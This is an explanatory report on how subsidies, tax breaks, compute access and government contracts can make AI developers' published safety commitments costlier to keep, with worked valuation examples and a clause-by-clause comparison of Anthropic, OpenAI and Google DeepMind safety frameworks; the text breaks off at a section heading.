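# When subsidies and deployment support work against AI safety commitments

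## What support and safety commitments are, and how they can conflict

Governments, suppliers and investors support AI developers with money, discounted computing power, guarantees and contracts. Developers also publish commitments about how they will keep their systems safe, and some of this support makes those commitments harder to keep. Suppose a government offers a company $100 million if it launches its new model by 30 June. The company has publicly promised to delay any launch if its safety tests go badly, and in May they do. Without the grant, a six-week delay to fix the problem would cost the company about $40 million in lost sales. With the grant on offer, the delay would cost about $140 million, because the company would miss the deadline and lose the grant too. The offer gives the company a stronger reason to break its promise, even though the government never asked it to.

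### Support

Support is anything of value that a developer gets on better than market terms, or a large contract that helps it deploy its systems. A loan counts only if its rate is below the market rate. Tax breaks, state guarantees and electricity sold below cost also count. Companies can give support too, for example when a chip maker sells to a favoured customer at a discount. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* lists two public cases: the European Union's AI Factories, which open supercomputers to AI projects, and a 2024 Japanese programme that subsidised new computing capacity.

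Deployment support is support tied to putting a system into use, such as a government contract, help with exports, or a payment for reaching a stated scale. It can also go to the developer's customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a subsidy that refunds a customer part of its bill for each unit of model use. The developer can respond by raising its licence fee, so some of the subsidy may end up with the developer.

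Governments give this support because they want economic growth, stronger defence and an advantage over rival states. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, a US order of January 2025 named all three when it made America's "global AI dominance" a policy goal. The institute argues that talk of a race with China helps companies by bringing them public money and by making any call for accountability look like harm to the national interest. Companies also ask for help directly, and the institute says OpenAI has threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government does not support it enough.

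### Safety commitments and stated safety aims

A safety commitment is a developer's published promise to test, limit, delay or withhold a system under stated circumstances. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off the first stage of training its next model until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is a safety commitment, but a loose one, because Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied.

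Such promises cost money. Anthropic told investors that safety measures may slow it against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason to publish them anyway, which is that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes how this works in hiring. Recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take an interest in the practice.

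Customers can also give developers a reason to invest in safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on an AI system bear costs when the system is unsafe, so its developer can charge them more for a safer one. Governments have also asked developers for safety commitments. According to a former official cited in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), the G7's 2023 code of conduct drew heavily on voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the Biden White House.

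A stated safety aim is a government's declared goal of reducing harm from AI, set out in a law, strategy, accord or procurement rule. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which is also a safety commitment for the six companies that signed it. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their AI tools do not break into computer systems in unintended ways, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, no agency clearly has the job of judging companies against the current agreements, and there is no threshold for when a company has failed to meet them.

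### Four routes from support to conflict

Support can make chips, electricity and borrowing cheaper for an AI developer. The deal may not mention speed or safety, but it lets the developer afford more training. Its rivals may respond, and all of them then have to decide again how much to spend on safety. Safety can rise or fall as a result. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that in a race between equals, cheaper computing power lowers safety only if the difficulty of achieving safety rises fast enough as systems get stronger. The contract alone does not provide enough information to determine whether that condition holds.

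Other support rewards speed or scale. The June grant does this, as would a bonus for reaching ten million users or a loan that a bank pays out in instalments as each new data centre opens. A few weeks already matter to the companies receiving this money. According to WPXI, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A contract may also require something that the commitment forbids. For example, a defence ministry might buy a model only if the developer lifts a use restriction (a limit on what customers may do with its system), such as a ban on choosing targets for weapons. The developer then has to give up either the contract or the restriction. Anthropic faced a similar demand in 2026, when the Trump administration wanted it to remove guardrails. It refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, according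 to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Developers sometimes drop restrictions without a public dispute. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI changed its policy to admit military users, and Google ended a long-standing ban on weapons uses in February 2025. Both changes came as the companies moved closer to national security work, so a link is plausible, but the timing does not prove that any contract required them.

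Finally, support can remove losses the developer would otherwise bear. A company that launches too early risks lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps bankruptcy, and those risks help hold it to its promise. If the state agrees to pay the accident claims, the company loses less by breaking the promise. The same can happen without a written guarantee if lenders and managers believe the government would step in. The AI Now Institute thinks rivalry with China has already made the big US companies too strategically important to fail.

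### When a government contradicts its own policy

A government's support can also work against its own stated safety aim, even when no developer has promised anything. For example, a ministry contradicts itself if its strategy calls for thorough testing before use but its purchasing office pays extra for delivery before the tests are finished.

Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. NATO, an alliance of governments, revised its AI strategy in 2024 and said that it must remain a proponent of responsible use. Kraus writes that in the same month it planned to adopt new technologies faster. According to a summary published in 2025, the plan is to put a technology into service within 24 months of identifying the need, and to accept some procedural risk in return. Kraus sees a greater tolerance for risk in this language. But two years can be enough time for careful testing, so the plan doesn't strictly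 contradict the strategy, though it makes the strategy harder to follow.

Whether a subsidy contradicts a safety aim depends a good deal on how the aim is worded. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the White House Accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. A government bonus for early launch would therefore not contradict the Accord's text, even if it hurried every company that signed. A contract that required launch before the auditors had finished would come much closer to contradicting it. A government can also remove a contradiction by dropping the aim. In its 2023 code, the G7 asked developers to test for biological threats, but Kraus notes that its 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety".

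### A conflict or mere tension

Support conflicts with a safety commitment when it makes the commitment more costly to keep or more rewarding to break.

In the simplest cases, subtraction is enough to test for a conflict. In the opening example, delay costs the company $140 million with the grant and $40 million without it, so the grant adds $100 million to the cost of keeping the company's safety promise. A state agreement to pay accident claims lowers the cost of breaking that promise. If an early launch carries $50 million in expected claims and the state agrees to pay four fifths of them, breaking the promise becomes $40 million cheaper. Support conflicts with the promise if it makes keeping it more expensive or breaking it cheaper by any amount. Whether the conflict is serious depends on how large that amount is relative to everything else the company stands to gain or lose.

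Suppose the government instead spends the same $100 million on outside safety tests of the company's models, and pays for them regardless of the results or the launch date. A bad result in May would still leave the company with a delay that costs $40 million, just as it would without the grant. This support does not conflict with the promise to delay. The two grants differ only in what triggers payment.

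A mere tension is a clash of aims that does not change these sums. Much of the pressure on AI developers is of this kind because it comes from ordinary business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* observes that the value of such companies depends on the spread of a technology that their own developers say could cause worldwide harm. This is a tension, but investors who pay the market price for shares are not giving the company support. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic has heavy fixed computing costs while its revenue depends on use, so slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Where the financing is on market terms, this pressure is part of the test's baseline.

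Insiders quoted in Mills's *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Gan tries to estimate how much of the haste comes from competition. In his model, three laboratories move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when they compete, but would take 69 months if they followed a common rule, chosen for their joint benefit, on how much computing power goes into research. The gap arises mainly because each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and because each wants the commercial prize for arriving early.

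Gan's figures are illustrative. He takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the model to match. In the model, if full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance, the share is 44 percent. Both shares are averages, because the result depends on which of the two causes one removes first. This pressure exists before any subsidy. A bonus for early launch would add to the prize, and only that addition counts as a conflict between support and safety commitments.

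A developer can keep its safety commitments even when they conflict with the support it receives. Anthropic kept its guardrails, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. A developer that gives way may not openly break a commitment. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit. If a payment depended on a June launch, the people making that call would have a reason to interpret a doubtful test result favourably, and to an outsider the developer would still appear to have kept its promise.

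### The case that support strengthens safety

Many people who worry about AI risk favour more support, for good reasons. One is that safety costs money that the market may not provide. The "safety tax" is researchers' term for the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an otherwise equal unsafe one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that safe systems might need targeted investment because of this tax, but warns that subsidised computing power still needs oversight. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* compares a regulator's tools. Audits and fines raise safety investment but reduce profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but they cost public money.

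Support can also directly reward developers for accepting oversight. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let a company gather large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to safety regulation. A developer that abandoned oversight would lose the chips, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful.

These arguments are sound, and this kind of support passes the test above, but it may buy only limited safety. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent if every competing laboratory must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed level. It falls to 4.1 percent under the common rule on research. On those assumptions, paying for safety work helps but does not offset the risk from the speed of the race.

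The other argument is that if someone is going to build very powerful AI, it may be better for a careful developer to get there first, with public help if necessary. Amodei holds that good practices spread faster from the leading company, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. A model by Jensen and colleagues gives his view some support. In it, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because a developer whose rivals can no longer compete is free to spend on safety. But in the same model, subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often lowers safety.

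Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to lead, and that by Amodei's own account it could set an example from second place. Competition with China may also leave more room to slow down than those who cite it suppose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the US, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not closely follow American work. It concludes that limits on US computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer tests would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from. These are estimates about policies that nobody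 has tried, and they weaken the case for haste more than the case for supporting careful developers.

Even someone who accepts the whole argument about leadership has reason to look at the terms of each grant. The argument for favouring a particular developer is that the developer delays a launch when its tests go badly. A payment that depends on launching by 30 June makes such a delay more expensive.

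## Listing the support and working out what it is worth

Anyone who wants to check whether support works against a safety commitment first needs a record of the support. The simplest record is a list with one line for each measure, showing who gives the support, who receives it, what form it takes, how much it is worth, how long it lasts and what event releases it.

Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres shows how much detail one entry in the list needs. According to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*, the state waives its 6.25 percent tax on servers, cooling systems, generators, software and electricity for up to 15 years. To qualify, a site needs at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years and 20 jobs that pay above the local average wage. A project with $500 million of investment and 40 jobs gets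 the exemption for 20 years. The exemption has no payment date because the operator saves the tax each time it buys something.

The line also needs a date, because the law offers "up to 15 years" today but an operator may get much less. On 9 November 2026 Texas lawmakers filed at least five bills to repeal the exemption. One would let the 138 data centres that already have the exemption keep it until their terms run out. Another, according to its author, would end it for them too.

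### What counts as a subsidy

The most widely accepted definition of a subsidy comes from trade law, in the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, which requires a financial contribution by a government or public body. Grants, loans, share purchases and loan guarantees all count. So do taxes the government would normally collect but doesn't, and goods or services it provides other than general infrastructure. ASEAN's *4.12 Subsidies (excluding export subsidies)* explains that the contribution must also leave the recipient better off and be specific. A measure is specific if it favours certain companies or industries.

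This definition is a good starting checklist, but it misses support that matters to an AI developer. A permit is not a financial contribution, so the definition excludes a quick approval, however valuable. In April 2026 large electricity users were seeking about 410 gigawatts of new connections to the main Texas grid. The governor has since paused grid approvals and environmental permits for data centres until an audit due in December is complete. If a finished data centre would earn $1 million a day, letting it connect 90 days before its rivals could be worth up to $90 million.

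Ordinary government purchases also mostly fall outside the WTO definition of a subsidy. The WTO text covers purchases of goods, but buying at the market price gives the seller no subsidy. The text does not mention purchases of services, and access to an AI model over the internet looks more like a service than a good. A large contract still belongs on the list, but its subsidy equivalent (the cash grant that would be worth as much to the recipient) may be zero, so the list needs a separate column for the contract's value.

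The trade definition also excludes support from private companies, such as a chip maker's discount, unless a government directs them to give it.

### Tax relief

Tax relief for data centres has more public figures than any other form of support, though many are estimates. One large proposal came from a developer, OpenAI. On 27 October 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House science office about a tax credit for chip manufacturing. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that he suggested the administration work with Congress to extend the 35 percent credit to AI data centres, makers of AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. Tom's Hardware gives the rate as 25 percent, which was the figure until Congress raised it in July 2025.

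OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the request in public that November, as Business Day (2025) reported. He argued that rebuilding American industry, from chip factories to transformers and steel, would help the whole AI sector. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee published on 18 November criticised the request as an attempt to turn a credit for semiconductor supply chains into a subsidy for OpenAI's data centres.

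The request had no cash value by itself, because the extension needed a change in the law. A list should record it as a request and give it a value only from the date of a law that grants it. If all the spending on a $10 billion data centre qualified, a 35 percent credit would be worth $3.5 billion. A 6 percent sales-tax exemption on the same spending would save $600 million.

Between 38 and 40 US states waive sales tax on data-centre servers, cooling equipment or electricity, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. In Virginia, the largest data-centre market, the state senate proposed in 2026 to end the exemption early, while the lower house wanted to keep it, according to Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. The state kept it. Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business incentives, has collected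 the costs that states disclose, which have grown sharply, in an analysis republished by AutoInformed.

| State | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Up to $1.54 million a year, expected in 2008 | About $1.6 billion a year | Mountain Media News |
| Texas | $14.6 million, first estimate for the 2014–15 budget | $3.3 billion, projected for the 2028–29 budget | National Law Review |
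| Ohio | $555 million in 2024 | $1.6 billion in 2025 | AutoInformed |
| Illinois | $10 million a year at the start | $370 million a year after four years | Bloomberg Tax |

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) disputes that these sums are subsidies. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, so an exemption for servers merely treats data centres like other businesses. If that is right, the state has not given up any money it was due.

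An analyst can settle this by checking what other buyers in the same state pay. In North Carolina a data centre qualifies only if it invests at least $75 million over five years, according to WHQR's *NC budget framework would roll back data centers' tax exemption* (2026). The Texas law has a higher threshold. A small company that buys the same server gets nothing from either law, so the data centre receives support compared with that company, though it may not compared with a factory whose machines are exempt under another law. Where the comparison is disputed, the list should give the full value and state which comparison produces it.

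Besides sales tax breaks, AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* lists credits against corporate income tax, exemptions from utility taxes, reductions in local property tax, and schemes that divert personal income tax. It notes that data centres can get these through general development programmes as well as laws written for them. Searching the tax code for "data centre" would miss the general programmes. In Oregon, property-tax reductions for sites owned by Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta came to $616 million between 2016 and 2025, according to Good Jobs First.

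### Computing time, power, data and credits

Some governments pay for computing directly. Beijing sets aside 100 million RMB a year (roughly $14 million) for firms that offer large AI models and covers up to 30 percent of their computing costs. Shenzhen sets aside 500 million RMB and covers up to half. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites these 2024 figures. Both the rate and the total belong on the list. If every firm received the full 30 percent, Beijing's money would run out once firms had spent about 333 million RMB on computing, and a firm that applied late might get nothing.

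The EU's AI Factories and India's IndiaAI Mission give developers access to computers instead of refunding their bills. Because many users share the machines, it is hard to tell from the programmes' total budgets how much support any one developer received. It is more useful to list the number of hours a developer received, the type of processor and the price it paid.

Access to data is harder to value than computing time, which has a market price. The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to bring together the national laboratories' computers and scientific data for AI research. Some of that data comes from experiments that no company could repeat. If a developer could have bought similar data, the price of that data is a fair estimate. If not, it is better to describe what the developer received and leave the amount blank.

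Support for electricity can come as a lower price, a tax exemption or a new power line that other customers help to pay for. North Carolina's exemption for electricity costs the state about $20 million a year, and officials estimate this could rise to $160 million if companies build every potential project. Legislative leaders agreed in May 2026 to roll it back, WHQR reports, but they left the exemption for servers in place. Industry officials say the server exemption leads operators to replace servers sooner and so gain computing power faster, which makes it relevant to the pace of AI development as well as to the state's budget.

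Taxes can also take back some of the support. Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption in 2026 but introduced the first statewide US tax on the electricity that data centres use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). The two measures need separate lines, and an operator's net benefit is the exemption minus the tax. Support through public land can be valued by comparing rents. If a government leases a site for $2 million a year and a private owner would charge $5 million, the support is $3 million a year.

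Cloud companies give AI developers credits, which are prepaid computing time on the supplier's own machines. Credits with a face value of $10 million are rarely worth that much in cash. The developer might have negotiated a 30 percent discount anyway and bought the same computing for $7 million. If it uses only half the credits before they expire, their value falls to $3.5 million. Credits may also be part of a wider deal. A 2025 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, found that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers differ in their terms on shares, revenue, control and exclusivity. A developer that gives up shares or promises to use only one supplier in return for credits gains less than the credits are worth.

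### Three worked examples

Subsidy equivalents make different kinds of support comparable. The figures below are invented, but the method is the same for real cases.

**A loan guarantee.** A developer wants to borrow $10 billion to build data centres. Lenders ask for 8 percent interest, or $800 million in the first year. The government then guarantees the loan, and the lenders accept 5 percent, or $500 million. The guarantee is worth $300 million in the first year, even if the government never has to repay the lenders. If the developer repays the whole loan after five years, it saves $1.5 billion in interest. Because money saved later is worth less than money today, those savings are worth about $1.2 billion now at a discount rate of 8 percent. If the government charges a fee of 1 percent a year for the guarantee, the benefit in the first year falls to $200 million.

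If a state with a 6 percent sales tax exempts a developer's purchase of $1 billion of servers, the exemption is worth $60 million. It is worth another $60 million if the developer replaces the servers at the same price while the exemption lasts.

Virginia's figures allow a similar calculation for a whole state. Data-centre operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in the 2025 fiscal year, and 5.3 percent of that is about $1.76 billion. State senators put the loss at $1.6 billion a year, while Good Jobs First puts it at nearly $2 billion, including local governments' losses. These figures are close enough to show that none of them is far off.

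**Cheap computing time.** Suppose a public computing centre sells a developer 10 million processor-hours at $1 each when the market price is $2.50. If the developer would have bought all those hours at the market price, the support is worth $1.50 times 10 million, or $15 million. If it would have bought only 4 million, it saves $6 million on those. The other 6 million hours are worth at least $1 each to the developer, because it chose to pay that, but less than $2.50, because it would not have bought them at the market price. It therefore gains less than $1.50 on each of these extra hours, and the support as a whole is worth between $6 million and $15 million.

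The market price in this calculation should be the price for a similar deal. A developer that rents thousands of processors for three years pays less per hour than a student who rents one for an afternoon, and using the student's price would overstate the value of the support.

### Who ends up with the benefit

The company named in the law or contract might not keep the money. Amazon received more than 83 percent of Indiana's sales-tax exemption for data centres in 2025, according to Good Jobs First. When a cloud company like Amazon rents its computers to an AI developer, the developer gains only if the exemption lowers the rent.

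Leases give some evidence of who gains. National Law Review advises Texas operators to check whether the landlord or the tenant would bear the 6.25 percent tax if the exemption ended. If the tenant would, it probably gets the saving now, although a landlord can charge more rent for a site where the tenant pays no tax.

Economic models show how support can also move between an AI developer and the companies that build products on its model. Qian and colleagues model one developer that serves two competing firms. The firms pay to adapt the developer's model to their own data and pay again each time they use the adapted model. When a government covers part of the computing cost of adaptation, the developer charges less for adaptation. The firms then adapt the model more thoroughly, their products improve and demand rises, which lets the developer charge more for use.

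In that model, the subsidy always raises the developer's profit. The two firms lose money only if computing costs are above a threshold, because they then adapt so little that the lower adaptation price saves them less than they lose through higher usage fees and the work of preparing more data. Consumers always gain, but their gain exceeds the subsidy's cost to the public only if computing and data preparation are cheap enough and the subsidy rate is not too high.

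With the per-use refund in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, the developer sometimes raises its fee by more than the subsidy. It chooses between a high fee and a low fee. The low fee brings in less money now, but it encourages the customer to use the model more and learn how to adapt it, which makes the customer less likely to switch to a rival. If that experience matters enough, the developer chooses the low fee.

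A subsidy can make the developer switch from the low fee to the high one. It increases use under either fee, but the developer earns more from each extra unit when the fee is high. Let *k* be the strength of the learning effect, or how much experience matters. The developer chooses the low fee when *k* is above some threshold, and the subsidy raises that threshold. The developer switches if *k* lies between the old threshold and the new one.

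The paper illustrates its subsidy results with a low fee of 0.8, a high fee of 2.5 and a subsidy of 0.5 per unit. With those numbers, a customer affected by the switch would pay 0.8 without the subsidy and 2.0 with it. The developer also makes the model harder to adapt. Its profit rises, but its customer and the public are worse off even before counting the cost of the subsidy.

This outcome occurs only with small subsidies, below about 0.53 in the example, and only when *k* falls between the two thresholds. Around a different threshold, where the fee is high in any case, the same subsidy can lead the developer to make its model easier to adapt, in which case customers and consumers gain too. The economic model also allows only two fee levels, whereas real developers can adjust prices in small steps.

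Evidence from other markets makes the concern plausible. The paper cites research on US housing vouchers, where more generous vouchers raised rents and did little to get tenants better homes or neighbourhoods. For an AI subsidy, a practical check is to record the developer's prices and access terms before and after the subsidy starts, and compare them with those in places without one.

### How a list goes wrong

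The biggest gap is undisclosed support. Fourteen states do not publish what they lose to data-centre tax breaks, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Utah cannot work out its loss because its legislature repealed the reporting rules nearly two decades ago, as the Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Mystery price tag* found. Virginia has published a total but not which companies benefit or by how much, according to The Center Square's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025), and a state total is of little help in judging one developer's incentives.

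Local deals can be harder still to find. A city may take legal ownership of a building and lease it back to the company, which reduces the company's property tax. It may also spend the extra property tax from a new development on roads and pipes that serve the site. Good Jobs First wants the US accounting rule on tax reductions to cover both arrangements clearly. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists filed public-records requests to get hard-to-find agreements for *Before Breaking Ground*, their guide for local governments. Legislators can sometimes get an estimate by asking for one. At a Wisconsin senator's request, the state's fiscal bureau projected a loss of $1.5 billion during the construction of four data centres. Washington State's governor has proposed banning public bodies from signing secrecy agreements about such projects.

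Disclosed figures can still mislead. The $3.3 billion projection for Texas covers a two-year budget, or about $1.65 billion a year. Mondaq's *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* gives the $3.3 billion without a period, so a reader could mistake it for a yearly figure and double the annual cost. In Georgia, Bloomberg Tax put the cost of exemptions at $625 million in one year, while Good Jobs First reports a projection of $2.5 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. The state had raised that projection by 664 percent, which may explain part of the gap, but the two figures may also cover different taxes. Both should stay on the list with their dates until someone can reconcile them.

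It is easy to count support twice when one recipient passes some of it on to another. If a state saves a cloud company $60 million in tax and the cloud company cuts a developer's rent by $40 million, the total support is $60 million, of which the developer gets $40 million. Adding the two would give $100 million. Similarly, Georgia's local governments expect to lose $1.1 billion in 2026, but anyone adding that to the $2.5 billion must first check whether the larger figure already includes it.

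The list should also separate announcements and forecasts from payments. Wisconsin's $1.5 billion figure depends on companies building all four projects as planned. A government may announce a $500 million programme, approve $200 million of grants and pay out $30 million before the programme ends. A developer in that programme has received only its share of the $30 million, though it may still act in the hope of getting more.

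Contracts cause the same confusion. A contract for "up to $500 million" sets a ceiling on what an agency may order. If the agency has ordered $20 million of services and paid for $12 million, the developer can count on another $8 million. The agency may never order the remaining $480 million. That amount still belongs in its own column, because a developer might relax a safety commitment to win those orders. But counting it as spending would make the support look more than 40 times larger than the payments so far.

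## Writing down the safety commitments so that they can be tested

To show that a developer relaxed a safety commitment to win a large contract, an analyst has to know exactly what the developer had promised. Developers' published policies run to dozens of pages and mix promises with hopes, background and advice to other companies. The analyst therefore has to extract each promise and record five things: what triggers the duty, what the developer must do, by when, which exceptions apply, and who checks compliance.

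The company that promised to delay its launch if its safety tests went badly did not define "badly". In a testable version, the company would promise that if the model answers more than 20 percent of the questions on a set weapons test, it will add filters and repeat the test before any customer can use the model. Government testers would be the only exception, and a named auditor would see the results. Anyone who saw the May results could then tell whether the company had to delay the launch. Researchers call a promise of this form an if-then commitment. If a policy names no checker, the record should note this, because it affects how far the promise can be trusted.

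### Three clauses written out

The table below applies the five fields to one clause from each of three developers. The first comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. The second comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. The third follows the wording of Google DeepMind's own summary in *Frontier Safety*, which lists version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the newest.

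| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk | A model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability | A model reaches a capability level that the company has defined as risky |
| Duty | Obtain a full review from at least one outside reviewer | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Reduce severe risks, following a plan prepared in advance |
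| By when | Send the report within a week of giving it to the board; ask for public comments within 30 days | Before deployment | When the model reaches the level |
| Exceptions | Anthropic may withhold details from the reviewer to comply with the law or protect its legal rights | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | None given in the summary |
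| Who checks | The reviewer; also a roughly yearly outside check that Anthropic followed its procedures | An internal safety group, which advises the company's leaders | The company, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |

Anthropic's clause is the most detailed of the three, yet it is still hard to tell whether it has been triggered. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major cause. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released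 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The outside review requirement applies to reports that cover a highly capable model. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects, it could argue that no such model exists yet. An outsider could reply that the threshold is the policy's definition of "highly capable", so the next heavily redacted report needs a review. The record should include both readings until Anthropic says which it accepts.

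The pace of progress is also hard to measure. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97, Zinner reports. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

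OpenAI's clause has a clear deadline but a vague duty. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds that the sections on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it would publish reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards and base approval decisions on them. An outsider can still test part of the framework by checking whether those reports exist and came out before the launch.

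Commitments also need a carefully defined trigger, because a developer may suspect that a model has a capability before it can confirm it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level, which calls for safeguards during development as well as before deployment. If suspicion is enough to trigger the commitment, the duty starts while OpenAI is still building the model.

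Google DeepMind's summary leaves most to the company's discretion. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a higher security standard, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. An auditor could test the security standard by checking for particular protections, but would have no way to test the phrase "where required or appropriate".

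### When a competitor's release changes the duty

The most important exceptions for anyone studying support are those that depend on what competitors do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the competitor's. Of these conditions, outsiders can easily check only the announcement.

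The reasoning is that if a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a weapon, a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm but still drives away customers. The danger is that each company can use a less careful rival to justify weakening its own safeguards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 60 percent. OpenAI could cut its rate to 70 percent and still be more protective than the rival, if it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed. A third company with the same exception could then do the same, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all three.

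Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 4 February 2025, had a looser condition. The company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It has published two versions since, so a record of this condition needs to include the version number.

Anthropic's current policy works differently, because it lists the situations in which competitors' conduct creates a duty:

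- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
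- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These rules don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which two or more companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in its decision to go ahead, it must publish that comparison. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report.

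Because of such clauses, support for one company can change what another company is obliged to do. Suppose Anthropic leads by eight months and its own policy requires it to delay. A government then gives the second-placed developer cheap computing power, cutting Anthropic's lead to one month. Anthropic's duty to delay could lapse even though it received no support and broke no promise. An analyst who looks only at the support each developer receives would miss this effect.

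### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

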